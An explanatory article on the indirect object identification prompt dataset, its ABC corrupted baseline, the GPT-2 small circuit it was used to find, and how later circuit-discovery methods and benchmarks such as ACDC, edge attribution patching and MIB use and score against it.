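# The IOI prompt dataset and its ABC baseline as a test for circuit discovery

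## The sentence-completion task and its prompt generator

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of ending a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, when the giver's name has already appeared twice. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". In 2022, five researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose this task to study how a real language model, GPT-2 small, arrives at such an answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes a program that fills sentence templates with random names. It also describes the ABC baseline, a corrupted version of the same sentences in which three unrelated names replace the original two. The researchers compared the model's behaviour on the two sets to trace which of its parts pick out the right name. The sentences, the baseline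 and the published map of parts have since become a standard test for methods that try to locate mechanisms inside language models.

### GPT-2 small, circuits and the logit difference

GPT-2 small reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The model has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Heads are labeled by layer and head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Only attention heads can move information about the names to the end of the sentence, so Wang and colleagues built their account from heads and left the MLPs largely unexamined.

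A circuit, in their usage, is a subset of the model's components that carries out a given behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, an experimenter replaces a head's output with its output on a different prompt, or with its average output over many prompts, and measures how much the model's answer changes. This requires pairs of prompts that differ in a single known way and an answer that one number can summarise.

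For IOI the number is the logit difference. Write IO for the indirect object's name and S for the subject's name. Then

logit difference = logit(IO) − logit(S) = ln( p(IO) / p(S) ).

The second equality holds because converting logits to probabilities means exponentiating each one and dividing by a common total, which cancels. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability software library TransformerLens, gives an example. On a prompt in which John and Mary go to the store and John hands over a bottle of milk, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35. The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely. Their probabilities are 70% and 4.5%, and "the" ranks between them at 4.7%.

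That stray "the" shows why the logit difference is more useful than the probability of the right answer. The probability of "Mary" also depends on whether the model predicts a name next, rather than an article or a pronoun. Subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" removes most of that effect and leaves the choice between the two people. "John" is a useful comparison because it is also a person's name in the sentence and occurs more often than "Mary". A head that copied every name equally would raise both logits together and leave the difference unchanged. A component must favor one of the two names over the other to change the difference.

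Redwood was openly looking for tasks of this kind. Its public appeal, *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics*, gave as its gold standard a rule that could be written as a Python function. It also required that GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that is "frankly not that good at most things", follow the rule. The appeal listed IOI but rated two other tasks, continuing a repeated sequence and generating acronyms, as better fits. In a companion post to the paper, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, the team called their approach "streetlight interpretability". They had picked a crisp, algorithmic behaviour because they expected to succeed with it, and they thought it was probably unrepresentative of how easy such work is in general.

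### From template to prompt

The generator is a Python file, `ioi_dataset.py`, which other researchers have copied into their own projects. The copy stored with the code for edge attribution patching, a later method for finding circuits, works as follows.

The file has 15 hand-written templates for sentences about two people. The first is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where [B] is the subject and [A] the indirect object. The code labels this template BABA, after the order of its name slots. A short loop then swaps the first two name slots of every template to make an ABBA version, in which the indirect object comes first. Muhia (2022) wrote out all 30 templates in *mecha_ioi*, an independent re-release of the dataset.

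The `prompt_type` setting determines which templates the program uses. "ABBA" and "BABA" each select one name order, "mixed" uses some of each, and a user can also pass in a list of new templates. The "ABC" and "BAC" options produce sentences in which two people jointly give something to a third, and these sentences still have a correct answer. These options are easy to confuse with the ABC baseline, which a different function creates by overwriting the names in existing prompts.

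For each prompt, the program picks a template at random and draws three names, redrawing until all three differ. An ordinary template uses only the first two. The program then draws a place and an object, fills the slots, and stores the text with the IO name, the S name and the template's number. The pools in this copy hold 109 names, eight places (such as "store", "hospital" and "station") and eight objects (such as "drink", "necklace" and "bone"). Thirteen templates have slots for both a place and an object and two have neither, so there are 13 × 64 + 2 = 834 combinations without counting names. With 109 × 108 ordered pairs of names, this gives just over 9.8 million distinct sentences in each name order. The random seed defaults to zero, so running the same copy with the same settings produces the same sentences.

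Suppose the program draws the first template, with Mary as [A], John as [B], "store" and "drink". The BABA prompt is "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to Mary". Its ABBA counterpart is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to Mary". Counting tokens from zero, with the comma and the full stop as tokens of their own, the labelled positions are these:

| Label | Meaning | BABA prompt | ABBA prompt |
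|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | first occurrence of the subject | "John", 2 | "John", 4 |
| IO | the indirect object | "Mary", 4 | "Mary", 2 |
| S2 | second occurrence of the subject | "John", 10 | "John", 10 |
| END | where the model predicts the answer | "to", 14 | "to", 14 |

The stored text includes the answer, "Mary", at position 15. END is one token earlier, and because GPT-2 cannot attend to later tokens, the answer cannot affect the prediction made there. For every prompt, the program stores these four positions in a lookup table, `word_idx`, along with the positions of the tokens just before and after IO and S1, the start of the prompt and a punctuation mark. An experimenter can then replace a head's output at S2 across hundreds of sentences at once, even if S2's position varies between them.

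Last, the program groups the prompts by template. Wang and colleagues needed these groups for mean ablation, which they used to switch off a component by replacing its output with an average over a reference set of prompts. The average makes sense only if the positions being averaged have the same grammatical role. Position 8 holds "store" in the example above, but "of" in the template "Then, [B] and [A] had a lot of fun at the [PLACE]". Wang and colleagues therefore averaged only within each template.

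### What the design buys

Every name, place and object is a single token. GPT-2 would split a rarer name into two or three tokens, moving each later word one or two positions further along than in the other prompts. An average over the group at one position would then mix S2 in one prompt with an earlier word in another. Wang and colleagues say they adopted the rule to keep these positions aligned. It limits the pool to common English names.

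Using both name orders keeps a model from succeeding by always choosing the name in the same position. If every prompt were BABA, a model could succeed by always repeating the second name in the sentence, and an experimenter could not distinguish this from tracking who gives and who receives. In an even mixture of the two orders, that strategy is right half the time. Setting `prompt_type` to a single order removes this safeguard.

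Having both orders also let Wang and colleagues replace the output of four heads with what the same heads produce when IO and S1 trade places. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred the giver's name. When they kept the order but put random names in the replacement sentences, the difference fell only to 2.45. The four heads evidently pass on where the repeated name first stood and, to a lesser degree, which name it was.

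The generator picks names at random because GPT-2 may have learned associations with particular names and pairs of names. If every sentence were about Mary and John, a head that always favoured "Mary" would look like part of the mechanism. According to TransformerLens, the model's final normalisation step alone gives "John" a logit one point higher than "Mary". Over many random draws, each name is the right answer about as often as the wrong one, so such preferences average out. For small samples, the generator has a stricter option, `symmetric`, which follows every prompt with a copy in which the two names are swapped, so that a fixed preference for one name cancels exactly within the pair. Among the tutorial's eight prompts, swapping the names in one sentence changes the logit difference from 1.72, when Sid gives an apple to Dan, to 5.28, when Dan gives it to Sid.

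Random places and objects serve the same purpose less well. They vary the wording without changing the names, but nobody checked that the combinations make sense, so the generator can produce "The hospital John and Mary went to had a kiss. John gave it to Mary". The authors acknowledged in their companion post that the results can be silly, and added in the discussion beneath it that the object may also matter to the model, since a bone could plausibly go to a dog while a kiss suggests a person. Because both candidates are people, the logit difference removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it.

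### Where the code and the paper differ

The paper defines an IOI sentence as an initial dependent clause followed by a main clause in which the subject gives an object to the indirect object. Only five of the 15 templates have that shape (one of them opens with "While [B] and [A] were commuting to the [PLACE]"). Nine consist of two separate sentences. In two templates, nobody gives anything. The pair "had a long argument", and afterwards one of them "said to" the other. These still test the choice between a repeated and an unrepeated name, so the task the dataset tests is broader than giving. The generator also cannot produce the paper's running example, the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, because the nearest template begins with "After" and the two that begin with "When" have the pair getting an object at a place.

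A less visible discrepancy is that the default "mixed" dataset has 14 templates, where a reader of the paper would expect 30. The setting `nb_templates` defaults to 15, the length of the template list, and the code takes half that number, rounded down, from each name order. It uses the first seven templates on the list in both orders, so eight of the 15 sentence frames never appear, including both that begin with "While" and the one about friends finding something. One of the two frames about an argument is among the seven, so about one prompt in seven ends in "said to". Passing `nb_templates=30` restores all 15 frames in both orders. If a study reports only "the mixed IOI dataset", readers can't tell which set of templates it used.

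The word pools also differ. Wang and colleagues report 100 English first names, but the copy in the edge attribution patching repository has 109, including "Crew", "Ford", "Prince" and "River", which are at least as familiar as ordinary words or surnames. Some names were also removed. Katie, Alicia, Samantha and Lindsay appear in *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI*, a 2024 post that tests the model on every BABA sentence the original lists allow, but not in the later copy. The post's main finding is that failures cluster on particular names, which suggests that revising the list could shift scores a little.

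The paper describes a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects, but the copy has 16. The paper's figure may be imprecise. Multiplying 100 × 99 name pairs by 15 templates, eight places and eight objects gives 9.5 million sentences, close to the post's count of roughly nine million, so the original lists probably also had 16 nouns.

### Baseline scores and the reference circuit

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the indirect object and the subject over 100,000 generated prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, and its mean probability for the indirect object was 49%. That is much lower than the odds suggest because the model also gives probability to continuations such as "the", "them" and "his", which the logit difference doesn't include.

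The logit difference varies widely around its average, with a standard deviation of about 40%. *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* gives no good explanation for this, but suggests that the model handles each template in a subtly different way and that the circuit found is the one most active across the whole set. The average also depends on the sentences used. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.evals* module, which has its own default templates and names, reports 5.476 for the same model on 100 samples. It also puts a start-of-text marker before each prompt by default, which may account for part of the gap. So 3.56 is a baseline for this generator, and a circuit's score on other IOI sentences, including later benchmarks with larger template sets, needs to be compared with the full model's score on those same sentences.

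The circuit that Wang and colleagues found with these prompts lists the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. At S2, Duplicate Token Heads such as 0.1 and 3.0 attend back to S1 and detect that the name has occurred before. Induction Heads such as 5.5 and 6.9 detect the repetition less directly, using information about the subject's name that Previous Token Heads write to the token after S1. Four S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), the ones in the swapping experiment above, carry this information from S2 to END. There it causes three Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) to attend mainly to the indirect object instead of the subject and copy its name into the prediction. Two Negative Name Mover Heads do the opposite, lowering the score of the name they attend to, and eight Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when an experimenter disables the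 regular three. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, although the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR conference site gives the total as 28, in the same seven classes.

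## What replacing the names with three unrelated ones removes

To find those 26 heads, Wang and colleagues needed a second set of sentences, which they call p_ABC. These sentences use the same templates as the IOI prompts, but three different random names, A, B and C, fill the three name positions, so no name repeats. For example, the BABA prompt "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" could become "Then, Alice and Kevin went to the store. Rachel gave a drink to".

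The ABC prompt no longer contains John or Mary, and no name in it repeats. Alice and Kevin are equally plausible recipients, so the sentence has no single right answer. The template, place and object stay the same, and every word keeps its position because each name is one token. The sentence still ends where a name is likely to come next.

These shared features limit what comparing the two prompts can find. Suppose a head raises the scores of all names whenever a sentence ends in "gave a drink to". Its output is nearly the same on both prompts, so swapping the outputs changes almost nothing. A circuit found this way explains why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it predicts a name rather than "the" or "them". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point about prompts that contrast Angela Merkel with Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components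 that respond to the difference, but not components that register only that the answer is a political leader. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) therefore recommend setting components to zero if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and replacing them with averages if that decision is taken as given.

### Averages within a template

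Wang and colleagues ran a circuit on its own by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over ABC prompts. They did this separately at each token position, so a head that belongs to the circuit only at S2 is still replaced by its average at END. Averaging removes what varies between the prompts, such as which name a head copies, but keeps what they share, such as the fact that the head is copying a name.

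"Interpretability in the Wild" reports noisy results from setting outputs to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on a head's usual output as a constant offset, so removing it can disturb computations unrelated to the task. Replacing the output with its average over the IOI prompts would avoid that problem, but every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the average would still carry the information that a name was repeated. Within one template and one name order, the average would also preserve the position of the repeated name's first occurrence, which the swapping experiments described below suggest matters more than the name itself.

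Each average covers prompts from a single template, so the number of prompts per template matters. In an average over five prompts, each prompt's names still contribute a fifth of the result, and an average over one prompt is just the head's output on that prompt. This is presumably why the dataset code lists every template group with fewer than five prompts, but the copy stored with the edge attribution patching code never uses this list or warns the user. A mixed dataset of 25 prompts across 14 templates has fewer than two per template on average. According to Miller and colleagues, the original faithfulness test used about seven ABC prompts per template, and the circuit's score keeps rising as the ABC set grows.

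### Path patching

The other use of the baseline was in tracing the circuit. Replacing a head's output everywhere shows whether the head matters, but not which later components use it. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to test a single route, from a sending head *h* to a chosen set of receivers. It takes four runs of the model:

- **Pass A** runs the ABC prompt and records the output of every head.
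- **Pass B** does the same for the clean prompt.
- **Pass C** runs the clean prompt again with every head held at its value from pass B, except *h*, which takes its value from pass A. The MLPs and normalisation steps recompute as usual. The experimenter records the values that the receivers would now have.
- **Pass D** runs the clean prompt once more, inserts the recorded values at the receivers, and lets everything after them respond normally. The drop in logit difference from the clean run measures how much the route matters.

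Holding the other heads fixed in pass C stops *h* from having any influence through them. This leaves only the direct route, including any MLPs along it. The team averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

"Interpretability in the Wild" found the circuit's heads by working backwards from the output. With the model's final internal state as the receiver, patching any of the three Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching either of the two Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7 and 11.10) raised it. The next receivers were the Name Movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend, and patching into them identified the four S-Inhibition Heads. Patching all four at once made the Name Movers attend more to S1 and less to the indirect object.

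### Separating the repeated name from its position

An ABC prompt removes both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, so a drop in the logit difference can't show which of the two a head was passing on. Targeted swaps can help distinguish them. For example, if Mary gives the drink instead of John, the sentence still has the same two names and repeats one, but the right answer is now "John".

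Wang and colleagues used such swaps to work out what information the S-Inhibition Heads send. They distinguished a token signal (which name occurs twice) from a position signal (where that name first occurs). They built six datasets, one for each combination of an original or inverted position signal with an original, random or inverted token signal. For each dataset, they replaced the four heads' outputs on clean prompts with those from the altered prompts. The table uses an ABBA prompt, where the original order of names is Mary, John, John. Kate and Paul stand for random names that keep the pattern of repetition, unlike the names in an ABC prompt.

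| Names in the altered prompt | Token signal | Position signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Kate, Paul, Paul | random | original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John, Mary, Mary | inverted | original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John, Mary, John | original | inverted | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Paul, Kate, Paul | random | inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 |
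| Mary, John, Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The fitted values come from the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok,

where S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and S_tok is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. The coefficients are easy to recover from the measurements. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.63 on average, and half of that is 2.31. Inverting the token signal lowers it by 1.98 on average, and half of that is 0.99. For a random name in the original position, the formula gives 2.31 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 2.31, which is 0.14 below the measured 2.45, or 4% of the baseline.

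Wang and colleagues report a mean error equal to 7% of the baseline, although the rounded figures in the table give nearly 8%. All six fitted values are too low, by 0.28 on average. Adding 0.28 to each reduces the mean error to about 3%. This probably means the model has a small bias toward the indirect object that doesn't depend on these four heads.

The position signal seems to come from the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. Patching those heads with an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-Inhibition Heads did, while changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8%. "Position" here probably means the distance between S1 and S2 rather than a position counted from the start of the text. Patching the S-Inhibition Heads from prompts with longer openings but the same distance between S1 and S2 changed the logit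 difference only from 3.56 to 3.57.

### The normalised score

Later studies often rescale the logit difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Zhang and Nanda (2023) use this form in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* when they restore clean outputs in a corrupted run. On clean prompts the logit difference averages about 3.56. An ABC prompt contains neither original name, so the difference between their logits should average roughly zero. If restoring a head's clean output raises the difference to 1.78, the score is (1.78 − 0) / (3.56 − 0) = 0.5.

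If the corrupted prompt makes Mary the giver, the model should favour "John" about as strongly as it favoured "Mary" before, so the corrupted value would be near −3.56. The same patched value of 1.78 then scores (1.78 + 3.56) / (3.56 + 3.56) = 0.75. To interpret a score, readers therefore need to know which corruption produced it. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, for example when patching a head pushes the model towards the wrong name.

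### How the code makes corrupted prompts

The function `gen_flipped_prompts` takes a clean dataset and a string such as "ABB->XYZ, BAB->XYZ", with one rule for each name order. Each rule maps the first three names in the clean prompt, written as letters to the left of the arrow, to their replacements on the right. A letter that appears on both sides keeps its name, and a letter that appears only on the right gets a random name from outside the original prompt. "ABB->XYZ" therefore turns an ABBA prompt into its ABC counterpart, while "ABB->BAB" swaps its first two names. The function does not change the answer at the end of the stored text.

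The function draws each new name separately from the 107 left in the list, so at least two of the three names match in about 2.8% of prompts. In just under 2% of prompts, the third name repeats one of the first two, which makes the baseline sentence an ordinary IOI prompt. The same seed can also produce different names in different runs, because the function draws from a Python set, and by default Python can order a set of strings differently each time it starts.

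A demonstration notebook stored with the edge attribution patching code passes the function the string "ABC->XYZ, BAB->XYZ", which has a C where ABBA prompts need a B. The function's check, meant to catch wrong patterns, misses the error because it only compares two counts of the distinct letters on the left, which are always equal. The error is harmless here because X, Y and Z are all new letters, so ABBA prompts still get three random names. They are different names from the ones the correct string would give, because the code sets the seed by adding up the string's characters. The error would matter if the right side used C for a new name, because the function would then put the original giver's name there.

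The same notebook also scores its corrupted baseline on the wrong names. After a flip, the dataset stores the third new name as S. Neither of the first two matches it, so the dataset stores the second as IO. In the example at the start of this section, S is Rachel and IO is Kevin. The notebook's corrupted logit difference therefore compares "Kevin" with "Rachel", while its patched runs compare "Mary" with "John". According to a comment in the code, the intention was to keep the original answer.

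Kevin is a plausible recipient and Rachel is the giver, so the corrupted value is probably above zero. If it were 1, a patched run with no preference between Mary and John would score (0 − 1) / (3.56 − 1) = −0.39 instead of about 0. The notebook's check can't detect this because it also uses the new names to score the corrupted run, so it returns 0. The error multiplies every connection's estimated importance by the same factor, so it doesn't change the notebook's ranking of connections, but it would affect a method that keeps only connections above a fixed threshold.

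### Other datasets with similar names

The code's `ABC_TEMPLATES` are for a separate task rather than a baseline. In these templates, two of three friends give something to the third. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used the four templates in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* to study a 370-million-parameter Mamba model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. They found results from two-name templates misleading because the task was too easy. The model answered about 96% of the three-name prompts correctly.

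Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's corruptions are also narrower than the ABC baseline. Three replace the recipient with an outsider, one for each of the three possible positions. The other two change which friends do the giving, so that a different friend becomes the answer. They also took the absolute value of the normalised score's denominator. Without this change, a higher score could mean a more wrong answer on prompts that the model gets wrong.

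The choice of intervention affected the result. Replacing each layer's input with its value on a corrupted prompt suggested that layers 0 and 39 were important, as did setting each layer's output to zero. Another experiment allowed only a few layers to pass task-relevant information between tokens. Layer 39 was in every minimal set of layers that could still do the task, but layer 0 was absent from 82% of them.

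*Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (Zhang, Hu and Wang, 2025) describes "corrupted inputs" that differ from clean IOI prompts in a single name. The text says a third name replaces the indirect object, but the examples replace the giver in the second clause. In one example, Amy and Laura get a snack, and Laura then decides to give it to someone. The second "Laura" becomes "Nicholas" or "Amy". With "Nicholas", no name repeats and both women are plausible answers, much as in an ABC prompt, except that both original names remain. With "Amy", the prompt is an ordinary IOI sentence whose answer is "Laura", although the paper claims that the corruption makes the two names about equally likely.

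### How much the corruption changes the result

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting S2 on 500 IOI prompts. One replaced the giver's name with the indirect object's, and the other added random noise to the model's vector for the name. They then restored one head at a time to its clean output and counted it as detected if the effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured the effect by the probability of the right answer, replacing the name detected one of the three Name Movers, neither of the two Duplicate Token Heads and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. Adding noise detected no Name Movers, one Duplicate Token Head and two S-Inhibition Heads.

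Part of the reason may be that noise pushes the model into states that never occur on real text. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give the indirect object 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they give it 0.26 and S1 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' values brought the normalised score back to 1.04 after the name replacement, but only to 0.49 after noise.

The choice of names to corrupt also made a large difference. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S1 and IO instead of S2, almost every method they tried found all three Name Movers. This makes sense because the Name Movers copy a name, and changing the names themselves exposes that copying more directly than changing which name repeats.

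The full ABC replacement cut the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Measuring probability then missed both Negative Name Movers, because these heads lower the right answer's score and a probability already close to zero has almost no room to fall. Measuring the logit difference still detected both.

Miller and colleagues asked how such choices affect the published circuit's faithfulness, which Wang and colleagues had put at 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues found that several small changes moved it:

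- Replacing individual connections between components, rather than whole heads, gave much higher scores. With the token positions specified in the circuit, the median was well above 100%, which means that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Using outputs from single ABC prompts instead of averages gave lower scores. The difference was statistically significant for whole heads but not for connections.
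- Replacing outputs at every token position, instead of keeping the circuit's heads only where the circuit specifies them, lowered the scores.
- BABA prompts scored higher than ABBA prompts.

The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before taking the percentage. Suppose the full model's values on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On the real data, averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores, and a few individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore score well on average but match the full model poorly on many individual prompts.

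Miller and colleagues concluded that a set of prompts determines a circuit only once the researcher has also chosen how to remove the other components. They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer with a known mechanism, built to compute the proportion of x's so far in a string. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input, so replacing its value with one from another input has no effect. Setting the value to zero, however, breaks the model. Earlier work had taken the connections needed under zeroing as the correct answer, then marked down three circuit-finding methods that used replacement instead. When Miller and colleagues took the connections needed under replacement as the correct answer, their versions of all three methods recovered it perfectly.

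## The published circuit as an answer key for circuit-finding methods

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, over many rounds of path patching. Researchers who later automated the search needed known answers to check their methods against, and this circuit of 26 heads was one of the few available. They have evaluated methods on IOI prompts by overlap and by faithfulness. Overlap compares the components a method returns with those in the reference circuit. Faithfulness measures how closely the returned circuit, run on its own, reproduces the full model's performance, and doesn't use the reference circuit.

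Overlap with the published circuit and faithfulness can rank methods differently. Suppose a model has two separate routes from the names to the answer, each a chain of four connections, and either route alone gives the full logit difference of 4. A researcher publishes the first route. One method then returns the whole second route, which is 100% faithful but has no overlap with the published circuit. Another method returns three of the four connections in the first route. It scores higher on overlap, because everything it returns is in the published circuit and it finds 75% of that circuit, but the broken chain gives a logit difference of 0.

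### From course exercises to automatic search

The most straightforward reuse is in teaching. In exercises from ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, students rebuild the published circuit with path patching, using the generator and the ABC prompts largely unchanged.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for circuits in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts from the full network of connections (edges) between components and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the value from an ABC prompt. If the model's output distribution changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. For IOI, they used 50 prompts from a single template.

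The reference circuit is a list of heads, but grading ACDC by overlap required a list of edges. Conmy and colleagues therefore connected every head in one class to every head in the classes it feeds, and added connections to and from the MLPs. This gave 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually. Varying ACDC's threshold gives a curve of correct edges found against wrong edges included. The area under that curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing.

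With the whole output distribution as the target, ACDC scored 0.869 on IOI. Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over components, scored 0.823, and a method that ranks components by their gradients scored 0.789. The order reversed when the target was the logit difference, with scores of 0.589, 0.707 and 0.836, so comparing methods with the published circuit isn't enough to show which is best.

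One eight-minute ACDC run found nine heads, all in the reference circuit, but no Negative Name Movers. Lowering the threshold added those, along with heads that are not in the reference circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Scoring by overlap treats these extra heads as the method's errors, but the reference circuit could equally be wrong to omit them. Conmy and colleagues thought the reference circuit probably included extraneous edges and left out more important ones.

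Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced later in 2023, avoids testing each edge separately. It estimates the effect of an edge as

effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the logit difference,

so a few runs of the model score every edge at once. The estimate is poor where the gradient changes between the clean and corrupted values, and a later variant averages the gradient over several points in between (integrated gradients).

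Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, split each activation into a part that comes from a chosen component and a remainder, then carry both parts through the model's equations. This requires neither gradients nor repeated patching. The starting part is usually the component's deviation from its average output. They typically average over 10 to 100 prompts and grade the result on attention heads, with a mean AUC of 97% across IOI and two other tasks. Edge attribution patching scored slightly lower on IOI, and ACDC took hours without doing better. ACDC's 0.869 is for edges, so it is not directly comparable with the 97%. Its score for components on IOI was 0.880.

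These methods mostly treat a head as equally relevant at every token, although Wang and colleagues had assigned each head to particular positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of ignoring position on GPT-2 small's IOI prompts. If an edge helps at one position and hurts at another, its scores can cancel when added together, making the edge look unimportant. Among the top 1% of edges, rankings with and without this cancellation differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% between rankings from different subsets of the data.

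Haklay and colleagues' remedy is to score each position separately, after grouping tokens into labelled spans so that prompts of different lengths line up. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so if IO and S1 have their own spans, ABBA and BABA prompts need separate circuits. They used 500 prompts for discovery and 500 for evaluation, with three unrelated names in the corrupted versions. Graded by faithfulness, their circuits matched the model's predictions at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore position. They kept only prompts that the model answers correctly, which matters for a test described below.

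### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) made IOI one of four tasks in a shared benchmark and stopped using the reference circuit to grade circuit-finding methods. Its rebuilt IOI dataset has 43 templates, 166 names, 319 objects and 247 places. Some came from the original dataset, and the rest were generated by ChatGPT and checked by hand. The training, validation, public test and private test sets share no templates or words. Every name is a single token in all four models tested, but places such as "car dealership" are more than one token.

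Each prompt comes with eight altered versions, or counterfactuals. Seven cover every combination of three changes: drawing new names, exchanging IO with S1, and exchanging IO with S2. The eighth, labelled ABC, is the one used for finding circuits, and it changes less of the prompt than the original ABC baseline does. In a prompt where Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick then offers someone a nail, it changes only the second "Nick" to "Bob".

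In all of the models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so every activation before "Bob" is identical in the two prompts, and swapping those activations changes nothing. The reference circuit's Previous Token Heads act at the token after S1, well before "Bob", so a method can miss this step without lowering its benchmark score.

Mueller and colleagues measure the faithfulness f of a circuit C with the normalised logit difference described earlier. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a model with every component replaced, and 1 means that it matches the full model. A method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. Two scores then summarise the curve of f against the proportion of edges, k:

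CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k from 0 to 1.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards components that help with the task, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises a circuit for falling short of the model or overshooting it, and 0 is best. The benchmark joins the measured points with straight lines, so a method that recovers nothing until it includes every edge gets credit only for the line from 50% to 100% of edges. Its CPR is 0.25 and its CMD is 0.75, the same scores as random selection on GPT-2 small.

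The table gives the main IOI results on the public test set. The last column gives results from a separate overlap test on a small transformer that the researchers trained to implement a simplified IOI circuit, so they know which edges are correct.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CPR, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | Edge AUC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
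| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP, using averages for discovery | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
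| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Exact patching is a real case of the disagreement in the opening example. It has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but does worse than random selection at picking out the known circuit's edges. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of this. They also note that it tests edges one at a time, while isolating a circuit means removing many together. Integrated gradients with interpolated inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Its scores on the private test set, 0.03 and 1.89 for GPT-2 small, are close to the public ones, so the result does not depend on particular names.

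A CPR above 1 means the circuits favour the right name more strongly than the full model does, which a method can achieve by leaving out components like the Negative Name Movers. A method's performance on small circuits barely affects its CMD. A method that recovers nothing with 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more scores 0.019 + 0.03/2 = 0.034. Five methods in the table do about that well or better on GPT-2 small. The 1,041-edge answer key is about 3% of the edges in ACDC's graph, so CMD is weak evidence of whether these methods can find a circuit of that size.

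### Does the reference circuit pass its own tests?

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. F denotes the mean logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without a set of heads K.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The 87% figure comes from a gap of 0.46, which is 13% of the model's score of 3.56. The circuit also does moderately well on other prompts, scoring 3.24 against the model's 4.11, or 79%, on ACDC's single template.

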